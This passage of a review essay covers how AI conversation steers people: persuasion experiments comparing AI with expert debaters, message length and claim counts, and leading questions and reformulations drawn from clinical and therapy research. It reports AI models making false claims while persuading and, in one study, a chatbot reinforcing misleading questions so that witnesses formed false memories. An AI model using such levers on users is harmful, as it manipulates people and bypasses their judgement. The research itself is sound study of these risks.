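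The debaters fit this explanation less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, bringing the total to four or five. The capped AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of about the same length. At 2.6 points per doubling, it should have beaten the debaters by three or four points, but they tied. Either the debaters were conveying something besides facts, or many of the AI's extra claims added little. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, with the capped AI included, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead of the AI, a difference just short of statistical significance.

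Much of the same team had already found signs that claims matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people in the UK about political issues. The models used one of eight randomly assigned approaches. Supplying facts worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Beginning by drawing out the user's own views did worse than the bare instruction.

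In those experiments, each extra claim was associated with an average of 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims would have lowered the capped AI's persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. This again suggests that claims add less when there are already many.

More claims also tended to mean more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to use made-up information became no more persuasive. But people are poor at spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

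It isn't clear why more claims persuade more, and the reason affects whether a cap would protect anyone from manipulation. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular user. In either case the user is weighing reasons, and a cap would withhold some of them. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. That is closer to bypassing their judgement, and a cap might reduce it. Hackenburg and colleagues list all three possibilities and say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

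Length alone can make a message more persuasive to a language model. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to change one another's answers and varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) the persuader could use. Longer messages were generally more persuasive, though the effect sometimes levelled off. The researchers then tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sending this reasoning along with the argument raised the success rate from 46% to 66%. The rate was 62% when random tokens of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 71% when the conclusion was repeated over and over instead.

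The content still made some difference, since reasoning taken from another model lowered the success rate to 32%. A person would soon stop reading a page of random tokens, so these figures are weak evidence of how much length alone sways human users.

A developer who wants an AI to make fewer claims can't rely on shortening its messages. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An instruction to be "as short as possible while still being persuasive" cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 but cut the claims by only about a third, so the shorter messages contained more claims per word. In another condition, called No Facts, the AI wrote 829 words but made only about seven claims.

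Short messages can also mislead people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for the right or wrong answer to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote about 70 words per question, or a human, who wrote about 14 and earned money for persuading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of their answers right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did.

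Length may explain some of Claude's advantage. When Liu and colleagues considered word count alone, it accounted for about 6.5 of the roughly 8 points by which Claude outdid people at getting its way, but the estimate was only borderline statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they also included the messages' tone and use of confident words such as "completely" and "totally". They therefore emphasise Claude's confident wording. However, the estimate for length was still larger, at 4.8 points against 1.4 for confident wording, though it was less certain. In the 2026 contest, the AI used fewer confident words than people did and still won.

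Evidence from ordinary variation in length is even weaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and tailored answers from an assistant, found that average answer length did not predict persuasion, but the experiment did not vary length independently of the other features.

Claude's advantage in the quiz also shrank with practice. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less likely to accept its wrong answers. After people had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. Users of everyday assistants may rarely get such a clear chance to catch a mistake.

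### One message or a whole conversation

A length cap limits each turn, but the assistant gets another turn whenever the user replies. Ten messages of 55 words contain nearly as many words as two messages of 294.

In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations averaging nine minutes with a single 200-word message that participants only read. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, so a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

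The comparison can't show whether conversation helped because the AI could respond to each person's objections or because it had room to make more claims. If responding to objections helped, the AI persuaded people partly by following them, since it used what they said to move them toward its own position.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin, Wharton Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) found no such gain from conversation. The researchers asked 200 people, in Hebrew, for their views on five public issues in Israel. Some participants then read one paragraph about each issue, and others discussed the issues on the messaging app Telegram. In the bot conversations, a second model shortened each of the bot's messages and matched them to the user's writing style. People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs.

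This result weakly supports the idea that conversation persuades mainly because it allows more words, since the bot kept its messages short. Each group had only 50 people, so the study could have missed a real difference, and no group talked to a bot that wrote at length. The researchers also counted only changes between yes and no, so someone who moved from strong support to mild support would count as unchanged.

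Results on AI persuasion depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Individual results varied widely, and differences in the model, the subject and the format (a conversation or a single message) together explained most of the variation. With only 12 comparisons, Hölbling and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered most. Several of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, so the average is weak evidence about the newer models that beat the debaters.

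### Long turns in a group

When several people share a chat with an AI, its long messages may leave them less room to talk to one another. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities. In their first experiment, they gave every group an AI facilitator and compared three models with the same instructions.

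| Facilitator | AI's words per discussion | People's words, all three together | People's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 226 | 122 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 539 | 116 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 579 | 100 | 10.9 |

People wrote less with the wordier facilitators but preferred them to Haiku. A company that chose its facilitator by user ratings might therefore pick one that people write less with.

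The loss was modest, though. GPT-5 mini wrote about 350 words more than Haiku, and the people in its groups wrote about 22 fewer. In a second experiment, groups without an AI wrote 134 words and groups with one wrote 128 or 132, depending on its instructions. A long turn in speech uses up time that others could have used, but people in a group chat can type while the AI's message is on the screen, so they lose mainly the time it takes to read it. The models differed in more than length, so wordiness may not fully explain the gap between Haiku and GPT-5 mini.

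The wordier facilitator did not always have more influence on the outcome, either. The second experiment compared two sets of instructions for the same model. One facilitator mostly summarised the discussion and wrote 186 words on average. The other looked for problems, such as people agreeing too soon without giving reasons, and wrote 120. Groups with the summariser gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 3.8 percentage points less than groups without an AI, while groups with the briefer facilitator gave it 5.5 points less. Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the difference between the two facilitators may not replicate. Still, the briefer facilitator apparently changed how groups divided real money, even though it wrote fewer words than the people in them.

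### What short turns leave out

If facts are what persuade people, shortening an assistant's turns also keeps facts from them. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, called persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness" in a commentary on the 2026 contest, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. Participants who talked to the capped AI did feel they had learned less. But that feeling isn't a reliable guide to how much they learned, because false claims in the contest were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as true ones were.

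A short answer can also lead a user more than a long one. Suppose a user asks whether to fix her mortgage rate for five years. An assistant could use 300 words to explain that a fixed rate protects her if rates rise, that she may pay a penalty if she sells early, and that a two-year deal might suit her better if she plans to move. If it writes only "Yes, a five-year fix protects you if rates go up," she can't take the penalty into account unless she already knows about it.

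The persuasion experiments can't show how often this would happen, because their AI argued for one side however long its turns were. *Just the Facts* gives some reason for concern, since an AI trying to be brief cut its claims less than its other words. If those other words include qualifiers such as "it depends" and "on the other hand", a length cap could make an assistant sound more certain than it should.

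However, longer answers don't guarantee that people take in the other side. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after accounting for length. The tutor may have written more to students who were already struggling, so the long replies may not have caused the confusion.

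Some experimental evidence suggests that longer conversations are harder to follow. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer dialogues and more information increased people's mental effort, which made them more inclined to stop using the AI.

Short turns do give the user more chances to change direction. After one sentence about the mortgage, she can ask, "What if I move?" and the assistant will probably bring up the penalty. She then chooses the topic herself instead of finding it in the fourth paragraph of an answer. But she has to know enough to ask, and a first-time buyer who has never heard of early repayment charges may just accept the yes. Long messages also carry a risk for people like her. In the 2026 contest, the uncapped AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue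 and 5.4 among those who knew more.

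## How the wording of a question steers the answer

A length limit does little to stop a question from steering the answer. "When do you plan to hand in your notice?" is nine words long, and a user who has only been thinking about leaving her job must either name a date or correct the assistant. Conversation analysts have worked out how wording steers answers, mostly from recordings of doctors and patients. One well-known trial tested the effect of changing a single word.

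### Topic, presupposition and preference

In a 2006 chapter on how doctors take a medical history, Elizabeth Boyd and John Heritage set out the usual account of how a question's wording steers the answer. The chapter draws on a single visit, according to Barnes and Woods's list of studies, but later researchers have applied its scheme to many other settings.

On this account, a question sets a topic and calls for a particular action, such as giving a number or confirming a fact. It also takes something for granted (its presupposition) and favours one answer (its preference). "How many cigarettes do you smoke a day?" makes smoking the topic, calls for a number and presupposes that the patient smokes. "You don't smoke, do you?" has the same topic but presupposes less and favours a no.

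The linguist Dwight Bolinger wrote in 1957 that people who ask questions subordinate themselves to their hearers because they crave an answer. Hayano, in *Question Design in Conversation*, thinks this view is too limited because questions impose so much on the person who has to answer.

*What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, found that clinicians sometimes followed a patient's account of a personal experience with a routine question about symptoms or facts, when they might have responded to the account itself. The question usually moved the conversation to medical matters. Most of these clinicians waited until the patient had finished, so they did not interrupt under the stricter definition.

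A question's presupposition is harder to reject than its topic, because almost any direct answer accepts it. A patient who says "about ten" when asked how much she smokes has agreed that she smokes. To reject the presupposition, she has to talk about the question instead of answering it. The form of a question can also convey how much the asker claims to know. "Are you sleeping badly?" leaves the matter fairly open, while "You're sleeping badly?" suggests that the asker is almost sure.

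In a chapter on medical questioning, Heritage describes a default he calls optimization, in which doctors word a question so that the easy answer is the one that reports no problem. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, give the example "So no blood in the stool?" Doctors tend to drop this default when a symptom is typical or the patient has already mentioned it, and ask, "Does your throat hurt?" The default is considerate, since "You've got blood in your stool, haven't you?" would frighten most people. But it makes the problem harder to report for a patient who does have blood in her stool.

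Geoffrey Raymond added in 2003 that the grammar of a yes/no question makes "yes" or "no" the expected answer, regardless of which one the wording favours. People usually give one of the two before they say anything else. When they answer in another form, they treat the question as faulty in some way. For example, someone who is asked "Is it the pay?" and replies "It's partly the pay" has declined to choose between yes and no, which takes slightly more work than saying yes.

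### One question, worded four ways

When the user in the worked exchange wrote, "I've been thinking about leaving my job," the assistant asked, "What is it about the job?" Even this mild question presupposes that the reason lies in the job. If she wanted to move closer to her sick mother, she would have to say the job was fine before explaining why she might leave.

The assistant could have asked any of these instead:

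| Wording | What it takes for granted | Easy to say | Harder to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's been on your mind?" | That something has | Whatever she wants to start with | "I don't know where to start." |
| "Is it the pay?" | That she has a reason she can name | "Yes" or "No" | "My manager, mostly. The work is fine." |
| "You wouldn't go without another job lined up, would you?" | That she might be about to leave | "No, of course not." | "Actually, I might." |
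| "When do you plan to hand in your notice?" | That she has decided to leave | "March, I suppose." | "I haven't decided." |

Each of these questions has at most ten words and leaves her free to say anything she likes. Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, all four would qualify as questions that give the assistant control, so a count of who had control would not show how they differ.

The question about notice is probably the most leading of the four, although it contains no opinion and sounds purely practical. Its effect may also last the longest. If she answers "March, I suppose", the assistant may then help her plan a March resignation that she hadn't decided on.

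Less leading questions aren't always better. "What's been on your mind?" gives the user the most freedom to choose a topic, but it gives the least help to someone who doesn't know where to begin. It also ignores what the user has just said, which a friend would be unlikely to do.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

For *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), John Heritage and colleagues ran a trial, because recordings alone can't show what a different wording would have done. In English, "any" goes naturally with negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" with positive ones ("I have some pain"), so the researchers expected a question with "any" to favour a no and one with "some" to favour a yes.

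The researchers recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a mid-sized Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with an acute condition. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns on a survey. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions and provided a short training video. In about seven further visits, the doctor asked that question just after the patient had presented the main concern. One question was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other replaced "anything" with "something".

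Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when the doctor's question used "something else" and 53% said yes when it used "anything else", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor...*, an official summary of the trial.

The researchers counted a concern as unmet if the patient had listed it and the visit didn't address it. In the ordinary visits, 37% of patients with several concerns left with at least one that was unmet and not trivial. "Something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with those visits. The trial gives this as an odds ratio of 0.154, and a reader can check that the two figures agree by applying the ratio to the 37%:

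odds in ordinary visits = 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.59

odds with "something else" = 0.59 × 0.154 = 0.09

share of patients = 0.09 / 1.09 = about 8%

The share fell from 37% to about 8%. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of "anything else" from chance (p = 0.12). Neither question changed the length of the visits.

The 78% comes from comparing visits where doctors asked a well-worded question with ordinary visits, where they asked fewer than 5% of these patients about further concerns. Not all of it can therefore be credited to one word. The gap between 90% and 53% is the better measure of the wording's effect, because both groups of doctors asked at the same point for the same purpose. With only ten doctors in each group, some of that gap could still reflect differences between the doctors.

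Asking "anything else" may also help more than the trial could detect. In *The effect of the question "Is there anything else?"*, Welch randomly assigned 200 patients at a family practice in Johannesburg to be asked that question or not towards the end of the visit. About 43% of those who were asked brought up something new, compared with 26% of those who were not.

For anyone worried about steering, the most interesting result of the American trial is that concerns missing from patients' lists came up no more often with "something else" than in ordinary visits, even though a question that favours a yes could have led obliging patients to think up extra complaints. As far as a trial of this size can tell, the wording mainly helped people raise concerns they had already written down.

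### Whether the effect held

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), a British team that included Heritage, ran a similar trial in general practice, reported in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*. They randomly assigned 21 doctors in southern England to three groups. One group asked, "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" Another asked the same question with "some" instead of "any", and a control group consulted as usual. They recorded 320 visits.

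The one-word effect did not appear. Patients discussed similar numbers of concerns in all three groups, and only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising every concern they had planned to. Four of them were in the "some" group, two in the "any" group and three in the control group.

But the British trial had little room to show an improvement. Some 113 of those patients had planned to raise more than one concern, and nine of them (8%) left something out, about the same share as with "something else" in America. In half of the recorded visits without the trained question, patients raised a further issue themselves. Leydon and colleagues suggest that British patients may be more active, or that free care may affect what people bring up. Their trial also included people with long-standing problems, and most participants reported high health literacy. It was a feasibility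 trial, so they did not test the comparisons for statistical significance.

The British wording may have weakened the effect too. "Is there something else?" is ordinary English, but "Are there some other concerns?" sounds slightly stilted, and a patient might react to that. Visits in the "some" group averaged 1.4 minutes longer than those in the other groups. Leydon and colleagues didn't regard this difference as meaningful, but it might matter to a doctor with ten-minute appointments.

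Stuart, Leydon and colleagues (2018), in *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations*, later coded 185 of the recordings. They again found no association between the form of the question and whether patients volunteered another concern, but warned that the numbers were too small for any conclusion. Asking early seemed to change when patients raised concerns. Patients volunteered 72 further concerns in the opening phase of their visits, 61 of them with doctors who had received the training. Under usual care, further concerns tended to come up when the doctor was already recommending treatment.

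The noun in the question may matter as much as "some" or "any". According to Stuart and colleagues, Robinson and Heritage used the American recordings to compare asking about other "concerns" with asking about other "questions". Patients were more likely to bring up a new problem when they heard "concerns". They tended to hear "questions" as referring to what the doctor had already covered.

No comparable trial has been run in Australia, but the result is popular there. Sarah White, who studies recorded consultations at Macquarie University, writes in InSight+'s *Managing multiple patient concerns in a GP consultation* that doctors like it because the change is so simple. She warns that focusing on one word can distract from the problem the trial addressed, patients' unmet concerns. She favours establishing early in the visit what the patient wants to discuss, but her team had seldom seen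 this in its ongoing research on general practice.

So the effect of "some" rests on one American trial that nobody has clearly confirmed or overturned. The case for asking early is stronger, but it doesn't apply everywhere. For *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016) interviewed 18 of the British doctors. Most found the question easy to use, and some kept using it after the trial. One felt silly asking it when a patient had just listed six problems. Another thought that asking a patient in tears about other complaints would belittle the first one. An assistant that asked a fixed question in every conversation would have the same trouble.

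### Opening questions

A doctor's first question seems to affect how much the patient tells. Heritage and Robinson compared opening questions across 302 visits with 77 American doctors. Patients spoke for longer and described more symptoms after an open question, such as "What can I do for you today?", than after a request to confirm something the doctor already knew, such as "Sore throat, is it?" In a smaller set of visits, patients also rated the doctor's listening more highly after open questions. These are associations, and doctors may ask for confirmation when the problem looks simple, which could also explain the shorter answers.

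A closed opening question, even a friendly one, can make it harder for a patient to raise a second concern. "Sore throat, is it?" shows that the doctor has read the nurse's note. But a patient who also wants to mention a lump has to confirm the sore throat first, and the doctor may ask the next question before she can bring up the lump.

In *Soliciting patients' presenting concerns*, Jeffrey Robinson shows that the open-ended questions "What can I do for you?", "How are you?" and "What's new?" each perform a different action. "What can I do for you?" suits a patient with a new problem, while "What's new?" suits one whose condition the doctor already follows. "How are you?" can pass for a greeting, so a patient may answer "Fine, thanks" before describing an illness.

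Many chat programs greet the user with a line such as "What can I help with?" By analogy with the clinical findings, this wording should make it easy to bring a task and a little harder to bring a worry with no task attached. Clinical recordings can't show how strong that effect is on a screen, where people can ignore the greeting.

### Answering past the question

People can work around the wording of a question, and recordings contain plenty of answers that do. Stivers and Tate describe a doctor who asked whether a boy was coughing "a lot". The parent answered, "Not a lot but it sounds deep," conceding that the boy wasn't coughing much but adding a more worrying fact. In visits for coughs and colds, researchers have associated answers of this kind with inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, so the person answering can also steer the conversation.

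A series of questions also reveals what the asker is thinking. If a doctor asks, "So no fever?" and then checks that a child's illness began only three days ago, an attentive parent can tell that the doctor expects an ordinary virus. Stivers and Tate observe that some parents use their next answer to resist that diagnosis.

Therapy clients also resist questions, even flattering ones. Clare MacMartin studied questions that presuppose a client's strength or success in *Resisting Optimistic Questions in Narrative and Solution-Focused Therapies* (2008). An invented example is "How did you manage to stay so calm with him?" Any straightforward answer accepts that the client stayed calm and deserves the credit. MacMartin found clients playing down the optimism, shifting the focus, joking, or objecting to the question instead of answering it. The client here might say, "I wasn't calm, I was exhausted."

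Clients can do this because they know their own lives better than the therapist does. It's harder when the person answering doesn't know what the question has left out. In a transcript from *Pain talk in hospice care*, a care provider asked a patient who was sitting still in bed whether she had "any pain at all right now". She said no. The provider checked twice more, then asked about getting up to walk, and the patient agreed that her legs were painful. Her first answer was true, but the question had limited it to that moment and favoured a no. If the provider had stopped there, they might have recorded that she had no pain.

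### An assistant that asks for context

Chat assistants have often asked users few questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a Google study by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash without special instructions asked no question in 90% of its first replies. The researchers examined whether an assistant that asked more would serve people better.

They had good reason to think so. Earlier researchers they cite gave language models written medical scenarios, and the models assessed them accurately. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, largely because people had trouble supplying the necessary details. Patients may not know that these details matter, and doctors learn to ask for them.

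Sayres and colleagues used further training and instructions to turn a Gemini model into a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context. They tested successive versions in four studies with people who had health questions of their own.

Ten people took part in the first study. One version of the assistant answered immediately and then asked questions, while another had to ask at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first. One of them said it felt more like talking with a doctor, and that being asked for more information before getting an answer made him more confident.

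In the second study, with 11 people, this version of the assistant gave longer answers along with its questions, and only one participant in ten answered a question directly. The others asked for more detail, changed to a related subject or corrected the assistant. Some hadn't noticed the questions, which were sometimes in the middle of an answer, and one thought they were rhetorical questions for him to think about on his own. Long turns therefore don't always strengthen an assistant's lead, since here they made it harder to notice the questions that would have given it control.

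After trying different layouts with 12 more people, the researchers settled on two columns, with the questions in the conversation and the best answer so far beside it. In a larger comparison, 130 American adults then used both this assistant and the ordinary Gemini model, in random order, for at least three minutes each. The researchers didn't tell them which was which.

| | Wayfinding AI | Ordinary model |
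|---|---|---|
| First replies with a clarifying question | 88% | 8% |
| First replies with no question | 4% | 90% |
| Average turns per conversation | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Average turns, when the user asked about the cause of symptoms | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Average turns, other health questions | 3.4 | 4.4 |

(The difference in the last row was not statistically significant.)

When participants compared the two directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its fit to their situation and its understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use for a future topic. The last result is a little surprising given how much more helpful they found the one that asked questions.

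Users' turns changed more than their ratings did. With the ordinary model, people more often asked it to expand on something, moved to a new topic or left early. One user asked about a pneumonia vaccine and then asked whether type 2 diabetes is reversible. With the Wayfinding AI, people far more often gave the details it had asked for. Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, control passed from the user to the assistant, and users generally liked the result.

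A sample conversation from the study suggests why. The user typed only "Normal acceptable range of platelets". An ordinary assistant could have answered with two numbers. The Wayfinding AI asked three questions, beginning with whether the user had had a recent blood test, and the user replied that their platelet count was 642,000. That is above the normal range, so the assistant could then discuss possible causes. The user may well have wanted to talk about their count from the start.

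In the same message, the assistant said that more information would help it find "the cause of your symptoms", which presupposed symptoms the user hadn't mentioned. Someone checking a figure for a school project would have had to correct the assistant. The user also answered only one of the three questions, which is one argument for limiting an assistant to one question at a time.

Several of the assistant's questions used "any", such as "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?" If the American trial is a guide, this wording makes it easier to say no and forget a minor infection. But the trial tested one question at one point in a spoken visit, so its result may not apply to a typed list. A developer could easily test this by changing the word for half of the users.

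The Wayfinding AI differed in screen layout as well as behaviour, and Sayres and colleagues say that their results reflect both. Another Gemini model classified the users' turns, using conversations that participants had chosen to share. Most importantly, the researchers measured how satisfied people were but didn't check whether they made better decisions about their health. Other work that they cite found that models performed worse when simply instructed to ask clarifying questions.

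### Leading questions and false memories

A question about someone's past can change what they remember. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 14% of those who had heard "hit" said they had seen some, compared with 32% of those who had heard "smashed into".

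Fifty years later, Loftus worked on a version with chatbots, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions in a written survey, a second answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third answered a chatbot running on a language model. Five of the questions were misleading, including one that mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. A control group answered no such questions.

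People questioned by the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as people in the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey. They accepted the false detail in about 36% of their answers to its misleading questions. A week later, they still had about as many false memories.

Those two ratios imply that the survey produced nearly twice as many false memories as the control condition, so the wording of the questions seems to have caused some of them without any conversation. The language model added a response to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with participants and reinforce what they said, so someone who accepted that there had been a car then read a confirmation of it. This exchange follows Mishler's three-move unit from the medical consultation, with the last move reinforcing an error.

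The experiment used a model from 2024 and questions that the researchers had written to mislead, so it can't show how often a current assistant would ask such questions by itself. Later work from the same laboratory is consistent with this result. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary or discuss the article with a chatbot. A chatbot that included false details produced more false memories than a summary that did so. That experiment varied the format and the false information but didn't isolate the wording of questions.

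Both "something else" and the question about the robbers' car lead the person who hears them, but only the question about the car supplies the content. A patient who says yes to "something else" still has to say what it is, and in the American trial it was usually a concern she already had when she arrived. A witness who answers the question about the car accepts a detail she never saw. None of these experiments compared a leading question with a long persuasive message, so we can't use them to rank the two. But a reader can at least see what an argument is meant to make her accept, whereas she may not notice a presupposition while she thinks about her answer.

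An assistant talking to the woman with the difficult manager could ask, "Is there something else that's making you want to leave?" That wording favours a yes but lets her say what the something else is. The assistant could also ask, "How long has your manager been undermining you?", though she had said only that the problem was mostly her manager. If she answers "About a year", she has accepted the assistant's description of her manager, and later messages can build on it.

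## How saying back what someone said can change it

In the invented conversation about leaving a job, the assistant told the user, "So it's your manager you want to leave, not the work." This dropped her word "mostly", and with it the possibility that something else was bothering her. Conversation analysts call a turn like this a formulation. They have studied formulations in psychotherapy for decades, and their recordings show how a few formulations can replace one problem with another.

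### Gist and upshot

John Heritage and D. R. Watson set out the usual definition of a formulation in 1979. One person sums up what another has just said (the gist) or states what follows from it (the upshot). If a friend says she has missed the last bus and her phone is nearly dead, "So you're stranded" is a gist and "So you'll need a lift" is an upshot.

Every formulation keeps part of what the other person said, deletes part and transforms part. Kurhila and Radice (2023) illustrate this in *Formulation* with one of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interview with a "Slimmer of the Year". She said that she had a shell that protected her, that at college she had looked "a matronly fifty", and that one weekend, completely alone, she had almost jumped in the river. The interviewer replied, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." The reply kept the crisis,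 deleted most of the story and made explicit what she had only hinted at. She said, "Yes, because" and carried on.

Among other details, the interviewer left out that she had been alone. The interviewer's "because" makes her weight the only cause, which suits an interview about slimming. She accepts this explanation when she answers "Yes, because".

People do sometimes object to how their words are said back. In another of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interviewee said that "we" had never hesitated to act where freedom was being abused. The interviewer took this to mean that they might again "use the law against unions". "Not necessarily against unions," the interviewee answered, and explained at some length that the unions had a proper role to play.

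Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005), in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, report that contentious formulations like this one seem to be more common in institutions than among friends. They cite Paul Drew, another conversation analyst, who suggests that friends usually have nothing to gain from slanting each other's words. But a radio host has to turn a caller's story into a topic for the audience, and a negotiator benefits from describing the other side's offer in a convenient way. Therapists, too, need to find a problem in a client's story that therapy can treat.

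### Why people tend to agree

A formulation is the first half of an adjacency pair, and it favours agreement. The other person can confirm it with one word, but to reject it they have to explain what was wrong and offer a better version. They may also seem to be complaining that nobody listened. Madill (2009) notes in *Construction of anger in one successful case of psychodynamic-interpersonal psychotherapy* that people therefore tend to soften a rejection and mix it with partial agreement.

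The wording also suggests that the new version came from the person being asked to confirm it. "Do you think you lack confidence?" is openly the therapist's idea, whereas "So you lack confidence" sounds like the client's own, and once she says yes, it's on record as her view. Antaki and colleagues argue that openings such as "so" and "what you're saying is" hide that the therapist's description isn't neutral.

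In one recorded therapy session, a client said he wanted more freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people, "simple stuff really". The therapist told him he was saying that he wanted to fill his days with things he loved "when you get your life sorted out". The client had said nothing in that exchange about sorting his life out first, but after half a second he said yes to a formulation that made these simple pleasures a reward for later.

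In *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* (Knol, Huiskes and colleagues, 2020), a patient went further and took over the therapist's words. She had been describing how her mother used to pick up spiders without any fuss. After ten seconds of silence, the therapist said, "tough lady". The patient chuckled, changed this to "a bit of a tough lady", and then remarked that she was calling her own mother that, although the therapist had said it first.

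### A situation becomes a shortcoming

The best-known case is in Kathy Davis's *The process of problem (re)formulation in psychotherapy* (1986). Davis began with a feminist criticism of therapy, that it treats problems with social causes as a woman's personal shortcomings. She wanted to see what this looked like in an actual conversation. The client in that conversation was a full-time housewife and mother.

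Young (2016), in *Problem Construction in Initial Sessions of Psychotherapy*, gives more detail from an earlier version of the study. The woman had taken a degree and then stayed at home, and she thought that losing her role was part of her trouble. The therapist, a man, thought she lacked confidence. Davis divides what followed into three stages:

1. **Defining the problem.** The therapist picked out certain parts of the woman's account and developed them through direct questions and formulations. Her circumstances dropped out.
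2. **Documenting it.** He gave evidence for his version. The woman resisted at first by mentioning occasions when it didn't apply.
3. **Getting her consent to work on it.** She eventually agreed with his account of her difficulties.

Davis concludes that the new version took "considerable interactional 'work' on the part of the therapist". The new version also changed what would count as a solution. If the problem is that an educated woman has nowhere to use her education, she might look for a job or ask her husband to do more at home, whereas the obvious remedy for a lack of confidence is more therapy.

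The therapist may still have been right. The woman might have lacked confidence and also been stuck at home, and a transcript can't show which mattered more. Researchers disagree about how to judge this kind of reshaping. Young reviewed ten studies of how therapists and clients define a problem in first sessions, and found that therapists mostly defined it. Several of the studies present this as a use of power. But in one of the ten, Beckwith and Crichton describe a cognitive behavioural therapist who steered a client's vague complaint towards anxiety by offering only two symptoms to choose from, and they regard this as expertise.

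The upshot can also be a label. Tony Hak and Fijgje de Boer analysed a psychotherapy interview, which Young also discusses, in which the interviewer first summed up a patient's trouble as being unable "to draw a line somewhere". The patient agreed, and the interviewer then concluded, "you are subassertive". The first summary was fairly close to everyday speech, and agreeing to it made the professional label hard to refuse.

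### From "sad" to "angry"

Madill's case shows the same three stages in more detail, over several weeks. The client was a woman in her forties who was divorcing her husband and lived with her elderly parents and two teenage children. She had eight sessions of a therapy that assumes people's problems come from disturbed relationships. In the second session she said she wasn't angry with her mother, but in the fifth she said she was.

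The idea of anger came from a story about her husband. He had promised to take the children to a funfair but got drunk at lunchtime, so she took them herself. She thought she should have made a big fuss, but hadn't, partly for the children's sake. The therapist suggested that when she got upset, "one of the things that can be happening" was that she felt angry and couldn't show it. This left out the broken promise and the children, who were part of her reason for staying calm that day, and made her restraint sound like a general trait. She said "mm", and nobody spoke for five seconds.

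Later in the same session, the therapist suggested that she might have a lot to be angry and upset about with her mother. "Not angry I don't think really bit sad about it," she answered. She said it just seemed a shame that they had never been close. He then referred to "what we've said about how if you're angry it comes out as upset". But only he had said it, about a different person, and only as something that could happen. He added that perhaps she "wouldn't even know" she was angry, and this time the silence lasted eight seconds. If she accepted that she might not know, her denial would no longer count as evidence against him.

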